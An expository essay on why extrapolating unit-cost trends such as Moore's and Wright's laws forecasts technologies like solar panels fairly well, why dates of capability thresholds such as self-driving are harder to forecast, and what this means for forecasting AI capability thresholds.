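# Why cost trends forecast some technologies well and the dates of new capabilities poorly

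## Forecasting a cost and forecasting an event

Technological forecasting means predicting how a technology will change, such as what it will cost in ten years or when it will first do a job that only people can do now. Governments use these forecasts to plan power grids, and companies use them to decide what to build. AI developers use them too, because several have promised stronger safeguards once their systems reach certain levels of ability and need to estimate when that will happen.

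Extending the past trend has worked well for solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, judge that such forecasts have done "quite well", while integrated assessment models, the large simulations of economy, energy and climate that feed into the UN climate panel's reports, used to greatly overestimate the future cost of renewables. Forecasts of when cars would drive themselves, however, missed by years. A popular explanation is that the solar forecasters were predicting a cost, which moves a little every year, while the car forecasters were predicting an event, which has either happened or not. If that is right, it matters a lot for AI, where the predictions people most want are dates.

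### Unit cost and the two laws

Unit cost is the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one standard unit of a product, such as a watt of solar capacity or a kilowatt-hour of battery storage. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used it to measure progress in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* because it applies to beer as well as to memory chips. They concede that it is crude. It leaves out qualities such as a computer's speed and size, and the unit itself can change, as the transistor has since the early chips. Much of the available data also records prices rather than costs, so a seller who cuts prices to win a market can make a technology appear to improve faster than it does.

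Two formulas describe how unit cost falls. One is Moore's law, which takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, the law is that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

c(t) = c₀·e^(−μt)

Here c₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since, and μ is the average yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. A technology's drift, its average yearly change in log cost, is −μ. A μ of 0.10 means that cost falls by about 9.5% a year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the average fall in the cost of solar modules since 1980 at about 10% a year. But μ can also be near zero or negative. Over 150 years the inflation-adjusted price of coal has varied within a factor of about three with no trend, and the cost of American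 nuclear electricity has roughly doubled or tripled since the first plants opened.

The other formula comes from Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer who studied the cost of building airplanes in 1936. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, replaces the calendar with cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

c(x) = c₁·x^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is cumulative production and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether the doubling is from ten units to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. The percentage fall for each doubling is the learning rate:

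learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Some papers include the negative sign in the exponent b, so their formula reads 1 − 2^b. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses this form to apply the law to the magnets and lasers of fusion plants.

Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a learning rate of 20% for solar panels. At that rate, a product that costs $100 today would cost $80 after one doubling of cumulative production, $64 after two, and $32.77 after five. Five doublings require cumulative production to reach 32 times its current level, which is easy for a product with only a few hundred units made so far and very hard for one already produced in huge numbers worldwide.

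### Why the two laws look alike

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws become the same law when production grows exponentially. The argument takes three lines. Suppose cumulative production follows x = A·e^(gt), where A is the starting amount and g the growth rate. Solving for time gives t = ln(x/A)/g. Put that into Moore's law and the result is

c = c₀·(x/A)^(−μ/g)

which is Wright's law with b = μ/g.

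Solar data fit the identity closely. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that over 41 years the log cost of solar modules fell by 0.121 a year while the log of cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio of these rates is 0.38, which matches the exponent they estimated directly and implies a learning rate of about 23%. They found similar agreement for most of the 51 products they studied. Part of the reason is that cumulative production is a running total, so a bad year for sales has little effect on it and it grows almost smoothly over time.

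So long as growth stays steady, then, a forecaster can hardly tell from past data which law to trust. The forecasts diverge when growth slows. Suppose production has doubled every two years, with a 20% learning rate, so that cost has fallen to a third over a decade. If the doubling time then lengthens to four years, a forecaster using Moore's law still expects cost to fall to a third over the next decade, while one using Wright's law counts only two and a half doublings and expects it to fall to 57%.

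Baumgärtner and Farmer expect something like this for solar and wind, because at current growth rates the two would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Their median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment. They consider that gap small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, and the choice between the laws an open question.

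The cause of the trend is also disputed. People usually read Wright's law as learning by doing, where producers get better at making something as they make more of it. But causation could also run the other way, since a cheaper product sells more. The Second World War offers a partial test, because the war, not falling prices, drove the demand for weapons. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used it in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) and found that production experience and a general trend over time both mattered, in roughly similar proportions. Our World in Data cites the same research as showing that experience drove the price decline, which seems too strong. Whether experience explains all of the decline or about half matters a lot to someone deciding whether to subsidise a technology, but much less to someone who only wants to forecast next decade's price and expects business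 as usual.

### Events with a date

A capability threshold is a level of performance at which a system counts as able to do a task. One example is driving across a city with nobody at the wheel and crashing no more often than a careful human. Crossing a threshold is an event with a date. A threshold that limits how often the system may fail, as this one does, is a reliability threshold.

Cost has a value every year, so a forecaster can see early that a prediction is going wrong. Someone forecasting when a threshold will be crossed has no such yearly check. Before the crossing, they have to find a proxy, a measured quantity that seems to move with the one that matters, and then decide what value of the proxy corresponds to the event, and they can get either step wrong.

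Forecasts also tend to run together four different events.

The earliest milestone is usually a working demonstration. Somebody shows the system doing the task, often once, on a route or with materials they chose, and it only has to succeed on that occasion.

Performance reliable enough to use is a much harder standard, because the system has to succeed nearly every time, in conditions that depend on the user or the weather. How much harder depends on how much harm a failure does. A translation tool can be useful even if it garbles one sentence in fifty, but a self-driving car that misreads one red light in fifty is not reliable enough to use.

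Regulators or legislatures decide when a technology becomes legal. They can permit it years after it performs well enough, or before it does if the jurisdiction is relaxed. Trends in the technology therefore don't determine the date of legal permission.

Wide sale depends on price, factories and demand. Price depends partly on unit cost, so a forecast of wide sale is partly a cost forecast.

Changing a single word in a forecast can change which event it predicts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 old predictions against what happened, and illustrates this with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 was correct, because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then was wrong, and they are still not commonplace. Some of the real forecasts were so vague that the checkers doubted their own reading. A 1964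 study from the research organisation RAND predicted that by 1984 the military would use a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament", although that description seems to fit the bazooka, which dates from 1942.

### How to score each kind

The usual score for a cost forecast is its error in log cost, the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast. This score depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a forecast that is twice the actual cost does as badly as one that is half of it, and the same percentage error counts equally for cheap and expensive products. In base-ten logarithms, as Nagy and colleagues explain, an error of 0.5 means that the forecast and the outcome differ by a factor of about three.

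The natural score for a dated forecast is its error in years. Mullins subtracts the forecast date from the actual date, so a negative number means the event came early. Mullins also counts a forecast as successful if the event falls within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A prediction made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003.

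A forecast's error in years can be calculated only if the event has happened. Of the 58 expert forecasts in Mullins's final sample, only 19 concerned events that had happened. Their average error was ten years, and the events came on average about six years earlier than the experts had predicted. The scoring is at least partly why the experts look too cautious, because the average leaves out the other 39 forecasts, whose events had not happened. A fairer method would give each of those a minimum error that grows every year. A forecast of 2018 for something that still has not happened in late 2026 is already wrong by eight years, and its final error is unknown.

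The two kinds of forecast overlap somewhat. A cost trend also yields dates, such as the year solar power becomes cheaper than a rival, and Farmer and Lafond use their method to estimate the probability of such crossovers. Dates may be harder to forecast when nobody has a well-measured trend leading up to the threshold, or when nobody knows where on the trend the threshold lies.

### The claim under test

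The argument from solar panels and self-driving cars to AI has four premises.

1. Unit-cost trends extrapolate with a known error. A forecaster who extends a cost trend will often be wrong, but can say beforehand roughly how wrong.
2. Forecasters have badly missed the dates for tasks that need high reliability, with self-driving cars as the standard case.
3. The cause is the kind of quantity, and not the forecaster. Anyone would do better with a unit cost than with the date of a threshold.
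4. AI forecasts built on computing power, and forecasts of when AI will reach dangerous capabilities, are predictions of threshold dates. They should therefore miss in the way the car forecasts did.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about the kind of quantity being forecast, and there is evidence against that premise. Experts have forecast unit costs badly too. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. If one forecaster predicts the same sort of quantity well and another predicts it badly, then the forecaster, or at least the method, makes a difference. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, likewise found quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones. They concluded that experts are best at predicting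 whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when.

In Mullins's data, 49% of the forecasts from quantitative trends passed the 30% test, compared with only 17% of the expert forecasts. This seems to fit the same pattern, but the difference could come from either the forecasting method or what was being forecast. About half of the trend forecasts came from a UN projection of urban and rural populations, which change slowly, while nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study and its lists of future inventions.

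Event forecasts have also been fairly accurate in some fields. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. About 80% of the predictions in computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers, and about autonomous and robotic technologies, were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why from their data. One possible reason is that computing had a steady cost trend, so many of its events were points on a falling price curve. If so, the contrast between forecasting costs and forecasting events would still partly hold, but it would be less simple.

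In AI, people can measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and extrapolate it much as they do a unit cost. They cannot do the same with a dangerous capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. A forecast that uses the compute trend to predict when a model will reach such a threshold also depends on a guess about how much compute the capability takes, and the forecast's error may come entirely from that guess.

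## How well unit costs can be extrapolated, and why

The argument from solar panels to AI starts from the premise that a forecaster who extends a cost trend can estimate beforehand how wrong the forecast will be. Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting. They picked a past date, forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They needed many products because most of their cost records covered only 15 or 20 years, and one short record gives little information about how forecast errors behave.

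They began with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data existed. Most of the data came from a public database at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. About two thirds of the technologies were chemicals and metals, and the rest included transistors, wind turbines, televisions, beer and DNA sequencing. They then dropped the 13 whose cost had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, which left 53.

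### A random walk with drift

The usual way to extend a trend is to draw the best straight line through the past values of log cost and continue it. Farmer and Lafond instead treated log cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's value is last year's value, plus a steady change, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) − μ + n(t)

Here y is log cost, μ is its average yearly fall, as before, and n is the shock, drawn from a normal distribution. The distribution's standard deviation, K, is the technology's volatility.

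The two approaches differ most after an unusual year. Suppose a shortage of raw material pushes a price 20% above its trend. The straight-line forecast puts the price back on the trend next year. The random walk assumes the shock is permanent, so next year's forecast starts from the higher price. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends it at the average yearly rate of decline from a recent window. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because the costs in between cancel out.

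### How the error grows

Suppose the window contains m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead. The forecast will be off for two reasons. New shocks will arrive during those τ years, and since the variances of independent shocks add, they contribute K²τ. The forecaster also has the drift slightly wrong, having estimated it from only m changes. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and a mistake in the yearly rate repeats for τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

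variance of the error in log cost = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

More data does not reduce the τ term, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m term is small at short horizons, but it grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record.

For a ten-year forecast from six years of data (m = 5), the sum is 10 + 100/5 = 30, of which 20 comes from not knowing the drift. With 34 years of data (m = 33), the sum is 10 + 100/33, or about 13, of which 10 comes from future shocks.

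The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, K, from the same short record. Allowing for this multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it at m = 5 and adds only about 7% at m = 33. It also replaces the normal distribution with the Student t distribution, in which very large errors are more common.

The formula has the same form for every technology. Dividing each error by the technology's own volatility and by the square root of τ + τ²/m should give errors that follow one distribution, whether the forecast is two years ahead for milk or fifteen years ahead for memory chips. Farmer and Lafond could therefore pool errors across technologies and forecast horizons.

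### What the hindcasts found

They deliberately set m at 5, so that each forecast used only six years of costs and left more years to test against. They made every forecast up to 20 years ahead that the data allowed, 6,391 in total.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as implied. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. In their revised model, each year's change includes a new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's. If θ is 0.63, an unexpected 10% rise in cost this year adds roughly another 6% next year. Some of this carry-over is an artefact of the data, because averaging prices over a calendar year makes successive changes look related even when the underlying shocks are not.

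"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" estimated θ directly from each technology's record and found an average of only about 0.25. It got 0.63 by looking for the value that made the predicted errors match the real ones. The higher value may well reflect other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time, and the paper considers a single value for every technology probably wrong. The correction is supported by the fit at all 20 horizons, since a single value of θ might not have matched the errors at every one. The pooled errors also passed a test against the predicted distribution with θ at 0.63 and failed it with θ at 0.25.

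The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) in a ten-year forecast for a technology with a volatility of 0.15, the value measured for solar modules. A factor of 2 means the actual cost could easily be twice or half the forecast.

| Data available | m | τ + τ²/m at ten years | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 5 | 30 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 2.9 |
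| 34 years | 33 | 13 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.1 |

These errors are large. Solar's cost has fallen by about 10% a year on average, so the expected ten-year decline is a factor of 2.7. A forecaster with six years of data and a typical error of a factor of 2.9 would have to put the chance that the cost is higher after ten years than at the start at about one in six. With 34 years of data, the chance is about one in twelve. "Known error" in the first premise means that the forecaster can state such odds accurately, even when the error is large.

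Forecast errors fell as the window of past data lengthened, up to 16 changes, the longest window that enough of the records could support, so it seems best to use all the available data. Volatility tended to rise with the speed of improvement. Milk costs fell about 2% a year with a volatility of 0.02, while the log of DNA sequencing costs fell 0.84 a year with a volatility of 0.83. Future costs therefore tend to be least certain for the fastest-improving technologies, which are the ones people are most excited about.

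At long horizons the hindcasts were slightly too optimistic, and costs fell a little less than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, the bias was too small to distinguish from chance. Beyond that there is some evidence of bias, though from fewer technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a 2021 comparison that found the opposite bias. For six energy technologies, expert judgment and models based on Moore's and Wright's laws all tended to predict slower cost falls than actually happened. The review also covers a trend fitted to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. Every count from 2014 to 2018 fell inside the predicted range, although four years is a short test.

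The 6,391 hindcasts amount to less evidence than 6,391 independent tests would, because they overlap and because a long record produces far more of them than a short one. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of them, about a fifth. But giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall result, and neither did dropping half of the technologies at random.

### Does it help to know production?

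Nagy and colleagues had already compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. The formulas were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, a law based on yearly output alone, one that combines yearly output with cumulative production, and one that combines cumulative production with time.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind and slightly worse at long horizons. The formula based on yearly output did poorly at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as current production. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fit past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison. With so few data points, an extra adjustable number mostly helps a formula fit noise.

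For all of the formulas, the error was already large at the start, and its square root then grew by about 0.025 a year in base-ten logarithms. Part of the initial error arises because the fitted straight lines need not pass through the latest cost. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so accuracy depends much more on the technology being forecast than on the formula used. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

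Lafond and colleagues applied the random-walk approach to Wright's law, using 51 of the same 53 technologies. They dropped DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. Their formula for the error replaces τ²/m with

(total future growth in log production)² / (sum of the squares of past yearly growth in log production)

If production keeps growing at its old steady rate, this term reduces to τ²/m and the two laws have the same expected error. If a government doubles the growth rate, the term is four times as large. For a ten-year forecast from 34 years of data, it rises from about 3 to about 12, and the sum rises from 13 to 22. So even if Wright's law is correct, its forecasts become less certain when a policymaker uses it to predict the effect of faster production growth.

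The hindcasts of Wright's law used the industry's actual later production, which a real forecaster would not know. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two also tended to be wrong at the same times and in the same direction, because cumulative production grows smoothly. If output grows about 10% a year, the yearly fluctuations in the growth of cumulative production are only about a fifth as large as those in the growth of output.

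The learning rate means little where production hardly grows. For American milk, the fitted exponent implies that cost falls by 83% with each doubling of cumulative production, but at the measured growth rate a doubling takes about a century. The exponent is unreliable partly because records rarely go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much each industry had made before its data began. When growth is slow, that estimate is large and strongly affects the exponent.

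A close fit to past data is also weaker evidence that a curve will forecast well than it looks. According to *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of space launches, each 1% increase in the total payload sent to space has come with a 0.34% fall in cost per kilogram, or about 21% per doubling. The curve explains 79% of the variation in cost over the whole period and 95% since the turn of the century. But the researchers already had these data when they drew the curve, so the percentages don't measure how well it predicts later costs. The formula that Nagy and colleagues discarded also fitted past data well.

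### Why costs fall smoothly

A product's cost is a sum of many smaller costs. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, showed how this could produce both Wright's law and a steady decline in cost. They imagined a product made of n parts, where changing one part also affects the cost of some others. Engineers pick a part at random and try a new version, which gives random new costs to that part and every part it affects. They keep the change only if it lowers the total cost of those parts.

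In a simple model, a single part has a current cost c between 0 and 1. Each attempt to improve it draws a new cost from that range, with every value equally likely, and the new cost is kept only if it is lower. An attempt succeeds with probability c, and a success halves the cost on average, so the expected fall per attempt is c²/2. As the cost falls, improvements get rarer and smaller, and each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. If attempts grow in proportion to production, the cost follows Wright's law.

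When parts are linked, improvement is harder, because several new costs have to come out well at once. If each change affects d parts, the exponent in Wright's law becomes

b = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of any single part. If γd = 3, cost falls by about 20% for each doubling, which is a typical figure in real industries. So a simpler design, in which engineers can change one part without disturbing the others, should get cheaper faster. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, an empirical study, reaches the same conclusion, as its title indicates.

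The model also helps explain why some costs fall more smoothly than others. McNerney and colleagues simulated products with seven parts, 50,000 times for each design. In one design, four parts were tied as the slowest to improve. Those four came to make up most of the cost, but they improved at different times, so their fluctuations averaged out. In another design, a single part improved much more slowly than the rest and came to dominate the total cost, which then stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever that part improved. Both products follow Wright's law on average, but a forecaster would predict the first one's cost well and the second one's badly.

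This theory of how costs might behave leaves a lot out. Real engineers do not search at random, and they redesign the links between parts as well as the parts themselves. Engineers in the model also reject every change that would raise the total cost, so the model cannot explain why nuclear power became more expensive.

Solar modules seem to have had several separate sources of improvement. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) wrote the cost of a module as a formula containing the physical and manufacturing quantities that changed over time, then calculated how much each one contributed. They treated research, learning by doing and economies of scale separately, as broader causes that act by changing those quantities. Trancik, presenting the work at a conference, said that better conversion of sunlight into electricity was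 the largest contributor between 1980 and 2001, at almost 30% of the cost decline. According to MIT News, other contributors include much larger plants and less waste of cells during manufacturing. If the largest source of improvement accounts for less than a third of the fall, the trend can continue after that source runs out, at least for a while.

Sales also help keep the trend going. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) points out that solar companies paid for much of their research with revenue from selling panels. Cheaper panels therefore led to more sales, which helped fund further cost reductions. This process can stop if nobody buys a product, because companies then don't build the factories in which it would get cheaper.

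Cost also has a measured value every year, so a forecaster can notice a bad forecast early. Past values let the forecaster estimate the volatility, and so the likely error, before making any forecast, and they provide thousands of test cases. Farmer and Lafond scored 6,391 forecasts from 53 products, whereas Mullins's sample of expert forecasts contained only 19 events that had happened. A one-off event has no volatility to measure and no earlier occurrences on which to test a method.

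### The technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond were interested in technologies that improve, so they dropped 13 that had not improved significantly. These were free-standing gas ranges, carbon disulfide, Brazilian ethanol, refined cane sugar, gas-fired power plants, hydrofluoric acid, sodium hydrosulfite, American corn, onshore gas pipelines, petrol, magnesium, crude oil and nuclear electricity.

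The test used each technology's full record, but a forecaster in 1975 would not have known which products would still show a decline in 2005. If a product's cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten, the test would tend to remove it, along with the bad forecasts made in the tenth year. This makes the method look better than it would have been in use, and the optimistic bias at long horizons is probably larger than the hindcasts show.

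The effect of dropping the technologies is probably modest for most of the 13. If a cost has been flat, the method forecasts that it will stay flat, with a margin of error based on its volatility, and twelve of the 13 had drifts within about 0.05 of zero. Refined cane sugar, for example, was one of the easiest products to forecast in the comparison by Nagy and colleagues, who did not select for improvement. However, Farmer and Lafond did not publish hindcasts for the dropped group, so their results don't show how large the effect is.

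Nuclear power is the serious exception. Its measured drift was +0.13 a year, with a volatility of 0.22. Over 20 years that drift would multiply the cost by about twelve, far more than the doubling or tripling that Farmer and Lafond describe in the same paper. The gap probably arises because the estimate depends only on the first and last years, so one cheap plant at the start or one expensive plant at the end can change it a lot. The product also changed, because later plants had to be safer, which costs money without producing more electricity.

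Still, the nuclear record is a stronger argument against assuming a learning rate than against extrapolating costs. Anyone who extended nuclear power's own trend would have predicted rising costs, so the expert forecasts that were too low for decades must have been based on something else. The rise also does not seem inevitable. Atouife and Jenkins note that costs have increased globally but that evidence from South Korea points to successful learning within one country. That would make sense if most of the experience belongs to local builders and regulators and does not transfer to other countries.

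*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) splits the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into fuel, plant construction, and operation and maintenance. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. Average efficiency then grew more than tenfold, which drove down fuel costs, but it has stayed at about 32% to 34% since the 1960s. Plant construction costs fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off.

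A forecaster in 1970 would have had nearly seventy years of falling construction costs to extrapolate, and the forecast would have been wrong almost immediately. More data reduces the error in estimating the drift only if the drift stays the same. Farmer and Lafond argue that their data include breaks in the drift, that their hindcasts include the resulting errors, and that the breaks are not large or common enough to make the forecasts unreliable overall. That is a reasonable answer for the average technology, but it is less reassuring to someone planning around a single technology that might be about to have a break.

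The coal study also gives a reason why the price of coal shows no trend. Coal is a traded commodity, so if its price were predictably going to fall, traders would profit from that knowledge until the opportunity disappeared. The price should therefore look like a random walk without drift. As engineers improve power plants, fuel makes up more of the total cost of electricity, and the price of coal sets a floor under that cost.

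The bigger selection problem is which technologies have cost data at all. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data probably has a strong sample bias because it consists of examples already published, often to illustrate an experience curve. A product that failed after three years has no long cost record to collect. Nagy and colleagues also remark that output rarely fell much in their database, so these tests provide little evidence about declining industries. The first premise therefore holds for established products that sell in growing quantities, but it has not been tested for new technologies with no record.

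### Where a single curve misleads

Wind power also has a cost floor, although it burns no fuel. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of building wind and solar farms into the main equipment and other costs, such as installation, permits and wiring. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of wind farms have not fallen in almost three decades of data. Their explanation is that turbines got cheaper largely by getting bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size.

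When part of a product's cost falls and the rest stays flat, the total can look like it is declining at a steady rate for years. For example, a wind farm might cost $100, with $50 for turbines, which get 4% cheaper every year, and $50 for installation, which stays the same. In the first year the total falls by 2%. Extending that rate gives a forecast of $82 after ten years, when the actual cost would be $83, a gap too small to notice. After forty years the forecast is $45 but the actual cost is $60, and the actual cost can never fall below $50. Most products probably have some parts that get cheaper faster than others, which may be one reason the hindcasts were slightly optimistic at long horizons.

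Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that the cost of wind electricity has a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour and will be about $43 in 2050. They checked this by withholding the most recent data and forecasting it, with good results. The conclusion depends on installation costs staying flat, and someone may find a cheaper way to install large turbines.

Global averages can also mislead about a particular country, because the cost of solar or wind power varies about tenfold between countries. For solar, about half of the variation in 2022 came from how much electricity a panel produces in each place, which depends mostly on the weather, and a quarter came from the cost of borrowing. For wind, borrowing accounted for about 40%. Experience curves don't predict interest rates, and Baumgärtner and Farmer assume that rates stay at present levels, noting that anyone with a better forecast could profit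 by trading on it. Installation costs are easier to predict, because a country that is unusually expensive tends to move back towards the world average over five to seven years, presumably as its builders learn from others.

They also warn against fitting a separate model to each country, as earlier studies had done. Each country's record is short, so a model with many parameters will fit its random variation. Splitting a cost into parts helps when each part has enough data to show its own trend.

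Electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, show what happens without that data. The older alkaline type uses a liquid electrolyte and cheap materials such as nickel. The newer type, PEM, uses a membrane along with platinum and iridium. Atouife and Jenkins asked how much it would cost to cut the price of the PEM stack, the core of the machine, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt at a learning rate of 20%.

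Halving the cost at that rate takes about 3.1 doublings, so cumulative production has to reach roughly 8.6 times its starting level. The starting level depends on whether PEM and alkaline electrolysers share a learning curve. The world has about 1 gigawatt of PEM electrolysers and about 23 gigawatts of alkaline ones. If PEM costs fall only with PEM production, that production has to reach about 9 gigawatts, and buyers would spend about $3 billion on stacks along the way. If the two types share one curve with the same learning rate, their combined production has to grow from 24 gigawatts to around 200, at a cost of about $60 billion. Reaching $100 per kilowatt would cost $41 billion in the first case and more than $890 billion in the second.

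Both assumptions are defensible. The two types serve the same purpose, and some manufacturing knowledge probably carries over, but their materials and supply chains are very different. Chinese and Western factories could also have separate curves if trade barriers keep knowledge from spreading. Most of a project's cost is not in the stack but in the supporting equipment and construction, where learning may be local, as it seems to be for nuclear plants. If learning is local, the United States would have to build about 54 gigawatts itself to bring those costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If it is global, the world would have to build about 189 gigawatts, but the United States would benefit from what other countries built.

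Atouife and Jenkins estimate that these choices together could change the forecast cost of American hydrogen by about $0.75 per kilogram, when hydrogen from natural gas costs about $1 per kilogram. Their estimate comes from scenarios, so it shows how much the forecast depends on the assumptions, not which assumptions are correct. Forecasters can extend the forty-year record of solar module prices directly, but for electrolysers they first have to decide what counts as experience to establish a trend.

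## Solar panels and batteries: what was forecast and what happened

Solar modules, unlike electrolysers, have a long price record, which Farmer and Lafond used to forecast future prices. They started from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt and assumed that the log of the price would keep falling by 0.10 a year. They gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Twelve years of later prices are now available to check the forecast.

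### The solar forecast in 2025

The forecast covers every year up to 2030, so its value for 2025 follows from the published inputs. The median is

0.82·e^(−0.10·12) ≈ $0.25 per watt

in 2013 dollars. With 33 yearly changes in the record, a volatility of 0.15 and the carry-over of 0.63, the error formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.3 at twelve years. The 95% band is two typical errors either way, from about $0.05 to $1.25.

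The actual price was about $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025, according to the International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics, as reported in PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026). Thirty-eight companies and research institutes compile the roadmap. US prices overall rose by a bit more than a third between 2013 and 2025, so $0.09 is roughly $0.066 in 2013 dollars.

The actual price was inside the forecast band but close to the bottom. The median forecast was nearly four times the actual price, and the forecast gave about a 5% chance of a price this low or lower. Panels got about 19% cheaper a year, twice as fast as the trend.

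Landing inside the band is a weak success, because the band's top is 25 times its bottom. The forecast was still useful for deciding whether to invest in solar, since it gave about a 93% chance that panels would be cheaper in 2025 than in 2013, but it would not have helped much with planning a factory's revenue. Without the correction for shocks that carry over from year to year, the band would have stopped at about $0.075 and the actual price would have fallen outside it.

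The forecast's score depends heavily on which panel price is used. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources into one series, and from 2010 onwards it uses prices of modules sold in Europe, which are much higher than the roadmap's figure. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives European averages for several types of panel. The table scores the forecast against two of these averages. Bifacial panels, which collect light on both sides, now lead the market.

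| Price in 2025 | 2025 dollars per watt | 2013 dollars per watt | Median forecast divided by price | Chance the forecast gave to a price this low or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry roadmap, end of year | 0.09 | 0.066 | 3.8 | 5% |
| Europe, high-efficiency panels | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.3 | 16% |
| Europe, bifacial panels | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 39% |

The roadmap's price seems the better match, because Farmer and Lafond took their recent prices from firms that track the whole market, and China, where panels are cheapest, accounts for about two thirds of new solar capacity. The forecast would look excellent if it were compared with the price of bifacial panels in Europe. But all three prices are below the forecast's median, so the median was too high whichever price is used.

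### Panels sold at a loss

Farmer and Lafond's solar record consists mostly of prices, which can temporarily fall below production costs. Dardour and colleagues report that module prices dropped by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies had built far more factories than the market needed. By 2025 these companies often sold modules close to or below production cost.

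A fall of two thirds is 1.1 in natural logarithms, while the trend implied a fall of only 0.2 over two years. If the roadmap's series fell by the same amount, the extra 0.9 is about two thirds of the forecast's total miss of 1.3, and the forecast would have looked much more accurate in 2022 than it does now. Part of the fall also reversed an earlier rise. Polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, cost $11 a kilogram in 2020, about $39 in 2022 and less than $5 in 2025.

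A price war of this size should also almost never happen under the random-walk model. Given solar's measured volatility, the two-year fall was more than three typical errors from the trend. This is less surprising because these two years were picked as the most extreme of twelve, but gluts still seem to produce bigger shocks than we would expect from the past record.

Some of the fall in panel prices may not last. Dardour and colleagues describe Chinese efforts to shut down excess capacity, the end of a tax rebate on some solar exports in April 2026, and European module prices that rose 5% to 14% in the first quarter of that year. They also cite factory inspections that found more serious defects in newer manufacturing centres. If makers cut prices partly by making worse panels, prices per watt in 2013 and 2025 are not quite comparable.

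The glut has also raised estimates of the learning rate. According to PV Tech, the roadmap now puts solar's learning rate at 26% for 1976 to 2025, up from 24.9% two editions earlier. A few years of very low prices were enough to move an estimate based on 49 years of data by more than a percentage point. A forecaster who uses 26% assumes that these prices reflect production costs.

### From panels to electricity

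The price of solar panels is different from the cost of solar electricity, though people who cite solar's success often move from one to the other. The average cost of electricity from new solar farms was $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the same as in 2024, even though the cost of building the farms fell by about 6%.

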